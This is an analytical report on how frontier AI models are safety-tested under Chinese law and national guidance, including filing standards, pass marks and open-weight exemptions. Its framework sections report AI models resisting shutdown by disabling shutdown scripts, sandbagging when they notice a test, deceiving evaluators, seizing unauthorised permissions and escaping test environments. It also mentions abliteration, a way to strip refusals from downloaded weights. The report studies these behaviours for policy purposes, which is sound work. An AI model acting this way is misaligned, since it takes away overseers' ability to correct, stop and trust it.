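# Safety testing of frontier AI models in China: law, practice and evidence

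## What safety testing of frontier AI means, and who could do it in China

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Researchers in China and the West have warned that such models could contribute to mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Together, these dangers are usually called catastrophic risk. Safety testing for catastrophic risk is the attempt to find out, preferably before release, how close a model is to posing any of these dangers.

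Chinese companies publish many of the strongest models that anyone can download and modify. It is hard to establish whether anyone in China tests those models for catastrophic risk, and whether a bad result would stop a model's release, partly because "safety test" covers several different activities.

### Three kinds of test

Chess gives a harmless example of each. Suppose a company sells a chess tutor built on a language model.

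A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when testers push it to do its best. For the tutor, that means finding the strongest opponent it can beat with every help the testers can think of, including time to reason, several tries and carefully worded instructions. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Testers might have the tutor play a losing game on a computer where it could also edit the file that records the position, tell it to play fairly, and count how often it edits the file. A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and other protections hold against misuse. If the company has told its tutor never to suggest moves during a live tournament, testers might pose as a customer who wants to cheat. They might claim the game is over, switch languages, or ask for a short story in which a grandmaster finds the winning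 move.

A tutor that withstands all of that still knows the move. Similarly, when a model declines a question about nerve agents, the refusal is evidence about the safeguard. The model may still have the knowledge, and rewording the question or retraining the model a little may be enough to draw it out.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, measures capabilities separately from safeguards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, measured the capabilities of the American comparison models with the companies' outer filters switched off, then measured safeguards with the filters on, as they are for the public. The testers left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so some capability scores may still be too low. GLM-5.2 also scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems when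 the testers left out a short answer format that its developer recommends. If wording changes scores that much in mathematics, a half-hearted test of weapons knowledge can easily understate the danger.

Propensity tests have a particular difficulty called evaluation awareness, in which a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

### What makes a test rigorous

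Seven questions help to tell a demanding test from a weak one.

1. Which hazards does it cover? A model may be useless to a would-be poisoner and very useful to a hacker, and a test for insults and rumours bears on neither.
2. How hard do the testers try to draw the capability out? Tools, repeated attempts, expert prompting and retraining can all raise the score.
3. Did anyone fix a red line beforehand? A red line is a stated level of risk or capability beyond which a developer should not release a model, or develop it further, without added protection. Without one, a company can look at any score and call it acceptable.
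4. Does the test precede release?
5. Is the tester independent of the developer? Independence has a price, since outsiders often see less of the model than the people who built it.
6. Does the tester publish the results, with enough of the method for others to judge them?
7. Does a bad result change the release? Outsiders can seldom observe this directly, because a company that delays or alters a model need not explain why.

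A test can do well on some of these and fail on others. CAISI is independent of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and published its methods at length. But Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026 and CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, so the findings came too late to affect the release.

### *Anquan*: one word for safety and security

Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina Project, observes that safety and security are generally the same word in Mandarin (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The word is *anquan* (安全). An English reader who sees "AI safety assessment" in a translated rule therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the drafters were concerned about nerve agents, leaked data or content that mocks officials.

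Chinese regulators have often used *anquan* to mean what is more clearly called content safety, or whether a model's output complies with China's rules on illegal, harmful or politically sensitive content. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that these evaluations focus primarily on preventing politically sensitive output. Senior officials use the word more broadly. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI threats that included cyberattacks, data leaks and risks to political and ideological security (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

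The Communist Party's own plans can be just as unclear. In July 2024 its leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not specify which risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official writing in the *People's Daily* called for research on the controllability of large general-purpose models, which is much closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety.

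But *anquan* can cover more than censorship. Singer and colleagues found Chinese institutes testing both for output that might damage the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks and tests for AI risks, says Chinese evaluation researchers are paying more attention to chemical and biological misuse and to power-seeking by AI systems, alongside the older subjects of toxicity, bias and content. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that a Chinese model "passed a safety evaluation" unless they know what the evaluators asked it.

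### Why open weights change what a test must show

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send questions to the model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines open weights as weights that anyone can download, use and modify for free, and that anyone with suitable computers can run outside the developer's app or programming interface.

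Downloaded weights do not include the protections that run on the developer's servers. The chess company might run a second program that reads each answer and blocks live tournament moves, but a customer who downloads the tutor can use it without that program. The download does include the tutor's trained reluctance, but a user can remove it with further training. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a technique for stripping refusals out of a model, and for that reason treats its own safeguard results, which cover prompting alone, as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model.

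The developer also cannot take back a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report that favours releasing models in tiers according to demonstrated safety, warns that open models cannot be contained once they are released. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models there, says the growing cyber skill of open models poses "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder). Users also copy and adapt the models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that adaptations of Chinese models made up 63% of all new adapted models in September 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and that no central source records who runs which.

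An open model therefore has to meet a higher standard of proof. The developer of a closed model can admit that the model has a dangerous capability but argue that filters will contain it, and can repair the filters or withdraw the service if they fail. That argument is weak for an open model. A convincing test has to show, before release, that the capability stays below the red line even after a determined user has removed the refusals and retrained the model. Keeping dangerous information out of the training data is one protection that remains after users download the model.

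Webster notes two practical limits on misuse: the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and an attacker needs skill as well as a model. These limits exclude many amateurs but do much less to stop a state or a well-funded group. Webster also reasons that because Beijing could certainly have stopped the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 and didn't, it did not regard the risk as unacceptable. That may well be right, but Beijing might also have allowed the releases because nobody had measured the risk.

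### Regulators, institutes and a network

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public AI services, and companies register these services with it through a procedure called filing. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial policy and standards for AI. One of its research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and leads the AIIA, an industry alliance that many developers belong to.

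Two other organisations appear often in the evidence on catastrophic risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research centre that builds and evaluates models. Concordia AI and the laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Concordia also runs a risk-monitoring platform, which it describes as an effort to evaluate models independently. It takes part in the field it reports on, and its newsletters and annual reports are a major English-language source on AI safety in China.

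The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) seems the obvious candidate for a national tester, since its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. In the preceding months, several groups had apparently been competing for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese safety institute. CnAISDA was formed as a coalition of existing institutions, which Singer and colleagues believe spared the government from choosing among the competitors.

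CnAISDA is a network centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, where it has its listed address and telephone number. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, are also at Tsinghua. Other members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT body, is an unusual member because it has little background in AI, and it may be there to argue for industrial growth. Singer and colleagues find it credible that CnAISDA has the government's support, but say the exact relationship is unclear.

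As of June 2025, the association mainly represented China in talks abroad and showed few signs of taking on its own tests. UK AISI, by contrast, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Any testing in the Chinese network is left to individual members, and Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of their evaluations sometimes unclear. Beijing also has a municipal safety institute, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that appears to evaluate Chinese models. None of these Chinese institutes is the regulator, so the organisations with experience of catastrophic-risk tests are largely separate from those with the authority to hold back a public service.

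### The developers, and how far they trail

Nine companies matter most for the evidence on testing.

| Developer | Background | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund's side project | DeepSeek V and R series |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud-computing group | Qwen |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up | Kimi |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Start-up from Tsinghua University, on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026 | GLM |
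| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up | MiniMax-M series |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Doubao; Seedance for video |
| Tencent | Internet group, owner of WeChat | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Search company | Ernie |
| StepFun | Shanghai start-up | Step |

The table does not cover every Chinese company with a strong model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, whereas the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Good testing practice at one Chinese company is therefore weak evidence about the rest, and a regulator who wanted to test every strong model would have many to get through. Release policies also vary. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed in 2026, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8.

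How far the best Chinese models trail the American ones depends on the measure used, and the gap has recently changed from month to month. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many benchmarks into one index. In late October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on it, 3 points behind the best American model (박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). By 8 December, no Chinese model was in the top ten. The best, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). This change is partly due to a harder version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex multi-step tasks. But the gap in performance also widened, as the top American score rose by 7 points in little more than a month and the top Chinese score rose by 1.

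The gap has usually been around half a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in its April 2026 evaluation, and judged GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber skills alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for those two Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The December scores suggest that the overall lag has since grown.

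*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do in absolute terms, however far they trail American ones. Chinese experts who find the lag reassuring told Webster that the Americans would probably meet any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block an open release. On the narrow question of testing, CNAS has the stronger argument. With a lag of six months, a capability that alarms American testers in the spring can be free to download by the autumn, and the warning helps only if somebody in China checks the next model for that capability before its weights are released.

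## The tests that Chinese law requires

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it, send the results to the government and wait for clearance. This duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, this covers any chatbot open to everyone. The Interim Measures leave the content of the test to a technical standard.

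The words about public opinion indicate what worried the drafters. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found that information control was a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, its rules on synthetic media and the draft of the Interim Measures.

### From training data to launch

The first full version of the test was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a national standard with nearly the same numerical requirements as TC260-003. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax are among the organisations that helped draft it.

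The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, contrasts it with the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. The numbers in GB/T 45654 matter mainly because the drafters wrote it to support filing, so a company that ignores them has to persuade the regulator in some other way.

The company must first clean its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, it samples the content, and if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" it must not collect from that source. It samples again after collection. Staff then read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates every week.

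The company next compiles test questions, puts them to the model and grades the answers, or pays an outside firm to do so. Under TC260-003, it then rates each provision as conforming, not conforming or not applicable, and attaches the evidence. If the company did the work in-house, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking legality must all sign the report. A filing can still succeed if one item fails. The company can show that another measure has the same effect, or explain what it has tried and how it plans to comply, which leaves the regulator a lot of discretion.

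Officials also question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC's local offices were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

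After launch, the company still has to refresh its test questions at least once a month, monitor the model's output and repeat the assessment after any important update. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that detects illegal content or misuse to promptly stop the generation, fix the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

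### Models that escape the procedure

These requirements apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures expressly exclude companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the rules concentrate on service providers and exempt both scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

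A laboratory could therefore train a model far stronger than any on the market and use it for its own research without filing anything. This is a serious omission for loss of control, because a model can exceed its permissions on the company's own computers even if the public never uses it.

Publishing model weights is the other large exemption. Uploading a file to Hugging Face is not a service to the Chinese public, so it does not require a security assessment first. Most of the big developers also run a chatbot or sell access to their models in China, and they have to file for that. TC260-003 added a commercial reason to file, because it requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator. This makes an unfiled model much less useful to Chinese businesses. But GB/T 45654 does not repeat that rule, and neither standard requires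 a developer to complete its filing before publishing the weights.

The exemption may change. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs that the government is considering treating some open models differently from others.

### The 31 risks and the pass marks

Both versions of the standard grade a model's answers against the same 31 categories of risk, in five groups.

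| Group | Categories | Examples | Minimum questions per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
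| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | 20 |

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 categories. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

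It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 categories in the first two groups. The other contains questions the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. Without this second bank, the easiest way to pass a censorship test would be to refuse everything that mentions China.

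The company then draws questions at random from each bank. The last column below shows how many failures a model may have and still pass if the company draws the smallest sample that GB/T 45654 allows.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Safety of answers, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
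| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The 2024 version splits the software check into a keyword check and a classifier check. Each has its own sample of 1,000 and the same 90% pass mark. The 2025 version puts the 90% pass mark in the main text, and the sample sizes and both refusal rates in an appendix headed "for reference".

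### What a passing model can get wrong

Suppose a company tests a general chatbot with the smallest question banks and samples the standard allows. If its staff read 1,000 answers and find that 100 contain a slur, an invented scandal, somebody's private data or another listed risk, the model still passes, because exactly 90% of the answers are clean. The model may also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. A model can therefore meet the standard with 115 bad answers among the 1,300 that people read, and the software check allows another 100.

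The failures can also cluster in one category, because the pass mark applies only to the sample as a whole. For example, the promotion of terrorism or extremism has, at minimum, 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank, so a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answers all of these badly and everything else well scores 97.5%. In the refusal test, the category has 20 of the 500 questions, so about 12 will be among the 300 drawn. A model that answers all 12 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96%, which is still a pass. The limit is 15 answers, and a random draw would include more than 15 questions from this category only about one time in twenty.

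So a chatbot that never refused to help a would-be terrorist could meet all the standard's numerical requirements. The CAC might well discover this with its own questions, and a sensible company would notice it, but the standard would not require the company to fail the model.

The company's control over the questions is another weakness. GB/T 45654 suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model during training and then retest it, which is a reasonable way to improve a chatbot's behaviour. But the standard does not require the company to keep these questions out of the final test, and a model can learn to handle familiar questions without becoming much safer on new ones.

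The test's 90% mark applies to the model's output before any processing, so a company cannot reach it by adding a filter to a model that gives unsafe answers. This makes the score somewhat more informative about models released with open weights, but only until a user removes the model's tendency to refuse.

### Weapons and hacking

None of the 31 categories specifically covers help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. An examiner could put a question about nerve agents under terrorism, national security or the catch-all category of other content that the law prohibits, but the test would still measure only whether the model gives an objectionable answer.

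The test uses plain questions to evaluate a model's safeguards, and a refusal does not show what the model knows. To measure that, testers would need a version of the model that does not refuse, experts who can judge whether the instructions it gives would work and, for hacking, a practice network to attack, none of which the standard requires.

The pass marks would be unsuitable for such dangers anyway, because they allow some failures. Fifteen rude answers in 300 would embarrass a company, which could then fix the problem, but a single complete and correct set of instructions for making a pathogen more contagious might be enough to cause a disaster.

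The general provisions in chapter 4 of TC260-003 tell providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the assessment that companies must submit covers chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore complete every required item without doing anything about weapons, and its report would still conclude that it fully met the requirements.

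The Standardization Administration of China left the filing standard's only sentence mentioning catastrophic risk out of the 2025 national standard. The omission makes little practical difference, since no test ever depended on that sentence. TC260 now covers such risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance.

### Rules added since 2025

Later rules have widened the law's reach considerably, though not towards tests of catastrophic capability.

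China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. The article does not require companies to test their models, though it may become a basis for testing. It is in the chapter on state support for and promotion of cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding duties for developers.

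The rules on human-like companion services bind companies. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July. They apply to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and exclude tutoring bots and office assistants. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. They must get parental consent for users under 14 and intervene when a user is at high risk, for example of suicide.

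A draft from December 2025 required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares the draft with the final rules and lists several softened provisions, but mentions no change to these thresholds, which suggests but does not prove that they were kept. Either way, the rules address harm to the user and include no test for weapons knowledge or hacking skill. User numbers would also be a poor trigger for such a test, because a model with few users can still help a competent attacker.

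The AI ethics review measures, which MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026, come closest to filling the gap left by the Interim Measures. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before work proceeds, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. Unlike filing, ethics review applies to research and development, so it can cover a model that the public will never use.

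It is much less clear what a committee has to examine. It reviews a project before the work is done, when there may be no finished model to test. In a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one article encourages the development of tools for risk assessment and auditing but does not require anyone to use them. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write supporting standards on risk assessment and review procedures. Those standards could require a developer to measure dangerous capabilities at set points during training, which the measures do not yet require.

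In an opinion on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim has to show that the provider was at fault as well as that harm occurred. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that, according to the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as systems become more autonomous. A company that skipped an obvious safety test might find it harder to defend itself, which gives it a reason to test. But the company still chooses the test, and a court considers the matter only after somebody has suffered harm.

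More requirements may follow. In early November 2026, press reports said China was planning safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, partly out of concern that advanced AI could escape human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises these reports, gives neither the text of the standards nor a starting date. Developers did not have to comply with the standards at that point.

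### Reliance on researchers and reporting

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Zhang said it depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This account comes from *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. The point about red-teaming is Ding's paraphrase.

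Zhang is an unusually credible source. The name Zhang Linghan appears in the lists of main drafters for both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654, and Zhang also led the drafting of one of the scholars' proposals for a national AI law and co-wrote the *Science* article. Zhang is also not hostile to the system. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an article for China Daily, Zhang praises regulators for stepping in when a particular use of AI starts to cause public concern, and calls this a "small, fast and targeted approach" that leaves room for innovation.

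This approach is a sensible way to deal with fake videos or manipulative recommendations, because the first cases are harmful but tolerable and regulators can learn from them, but it is much less suited to a danger whose first case might kill thousands of people.

On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They divide incidents into three types: harmful content, data security and cyberattacks on the AI system itself. They also set four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security belongs in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data in the second. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams, hold drills, keep their test libraries up to date and notify regulators of significant incidents.

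One of the guidelines' examples of harmful content, an AI system that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data, is related to a catastrophic risk. AI Safety in China found no reference to other dangerous misuse, such as weapons, or to loss of control, but expects that companies could later use the same teams and channels to address those risks.

Both this system and Article 14 apply once something has gone wrong in a service. Neither clearly covers a laboratory that discovers, before launch, that its new model can design a pathogen or copy itself to another server. Nothing has leaked and no user has misused the model, so there may be no incident to report. Yet a report would be most useful at this point, because the government could still prevent the release. Under the rules described here, the decision to report seems to rest largely with the researchers, much as Zhang indicated.

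### The case for the Chinese system

The filing system has strengths that critics who dismiss it as censorship tend to overlook. Companies must test a chatbot before launch against pass marks fixed in advance, and named managers sign the report. Officials can put questions to the model and withhold clearance, and important updates lead to a new assessment. In many other countries, a company can launch a chatbot without showing a regulator any test results. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement intensified during the year, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

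A government with these powers could add tests for catastrophic risk faster than one that first had to establish its right to see the model. The companies already have assessment staff and reporting routines, and they heed the CAC.

Others see the same system as lenient. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's light regulation might give its AI companies a short-term advantage over Western rivals while delaying regulation in ways that could end in accidents "and even disasters". The two views are compatible because Chinese regulators are strict about what a public chatbot says but have so far asked little about what a model can do. In the introduction to its translation of GB/T 45654, CSET questions how enforceable the standard's more demanding provisions are, since Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

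The powers would be easy to extend on paper but harder to use well. If the drafters added weapons as a 32nd category, companies would write 20 or 50 questions about them, the models would refuse to answer most of these, and the CAC would receive another refusal rate. To learn anything about capability, the CAC would have to require a different kind of test, find biologists and security experts to run it, and decide which result should stop a release. It would also have to extend the rules to published weights and internal models. Otherwise, a developer with an alarming result could cancel its chatbot and legally publish the model's weights instead.

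## National guidance on catastrophic risk

TC260, the committee that wrote the filing test, has discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at some length in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. It has published a version every September since 2024, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that even the first dealt substantially with frontier risks. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

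The CAC guided the drafting of the framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that took part with research institutes and companies: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. The text is therefore good evidence of what worries the regulator. It is also very broad. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, so the catastrophic ones are listed alongside biased output and job losses.

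### Weapons

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of the training data and get better at tracing what people use their systems for.

Version 2.0 added the risk that extremists might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. This gets around the first remedy, filtering the training data, because the model can find what its developers left out. Filtering is still worth doing, but neither remedy includes measuring what the finished model can do with and without documents to consult, which a developer needs to do to know whether the filtering worked.

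Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the coverage of extreme risks was among the most important changes in version 2.0, because it brought AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI into policy. Other official documents were narrower. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, China's arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals, but not AI risks involving other weapons or cyber misuse.

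TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses the term "catastrophic risks" in its opening principles and calls for active research into agreed principles for dealing with them. It also promises timely measures against risks to human survival and development, whereas the matching promise in version 1.0 covered only national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. Yet the opening principles also make innovation the first priority and promise developers room to make mistakes. The research is also an early step, because a red line would need agreed principles, a threshold derived from them, and then a test that shows when a model has crossed it.

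### Cyberattack

Version 1.0 described AI mainly as a tool that human attackers could use to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords or write phishing emails. It also mentioned AI-designed cyber weapons, under the misuse of dual-use technology. Version 3.0 has a separate heading for the effect of AI on cybersecurity and lists three dangers under it.

The first danger is that more people can carry out attacks, because someone with little training can now launch a complex one by describing it in ordinary language. The second is that defences may fall behind, because protection based on fixed rules and known samples can fail against attacks that adapt. The third is that, even without an attacker, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) may decide that breaking into another system would help it reach a legitimate goal, and do so. TC260 warns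 that in severe cases this could cause a large-scale incident without warning, and cites research in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks and broke out of their test environments.

That supports testing Chinese models before release, but Chinese officials also worry about foreign ones. The day before version 3.0 appeared, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Testing DeepSeek or Kimi would not reduce that threat, so Beijing needs better defences against it.

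### Loss of control

The treatment of loss of control changed most. In 2024, TC260 listed it last, among the ethical risks, under a heading about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". TC260 said an AI system might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The two countermeasures for ethical risks did little to address this. One was to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other was to have emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government.

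Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a governance principle of preventing loss of control. It also proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers install "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

Version 3.0 suggests that models may not always let people use an off switch. TC260 now lists behaviour that departs from what developers expect among the present defects of models. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In examples given in a separate box, some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or disguised what they had done, to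 get a more favourable assessment. Others escaped their isolated environment and broke into real systems outside it while trying to raise their test scores.

The box cites industry reports for these cases and names no models, so it is not evidence that anyone in China had run such tests. But similar incidents were in the news that summer. The Straits Times mentions a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, which Hugging Face investigated, and an August incident in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British test environment.

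The framework concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes its safety harder to evaluate. The evaluation problem, known as evaluation awareness, matters for the rest of the framework because a low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the model hid what it can do.

The preface goes further, describing AI as already showing signs of "self-acceleration", in which models improve themselves. It calls for attention to whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Shortly before, China's AI regulator had flagged two risks, loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* brief of 10 September 2026.

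### What developers should test

In version 1.0, TC260 called for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. It also wanted AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold" to be registered and to have safety protection from design to maintenance. The registration proposal was sensible because it would have tied oversight to what a model can do, but TC260 did not specify the threshold. Filing still depends on whether a company offers a service to the public.

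New guidance a year later again called for a safety assessment system. It also gave open models much more attention, and warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models. In response, it said developers should assess more thoroughly how flaws pass from foundation models and open models into the products built on them. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, with good reason, since a model without flaws can still be useful to a criminal.

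Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove the protections from an open model. It adds that outsiders struggle to audit a closed model's protections because the developer designs them alone and in private. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and describe a role for independent evaluators and security researchers in testing open models. No rule requires developers to commission outside assessments.

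It is less clear how much of this testing already takes place. Two officials gave different impressions in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report of 17 September. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said China had built a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that compliance testing was incomplete, and that routine professional testing of safety guardrails, and for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, "urgently needs to be filled in".

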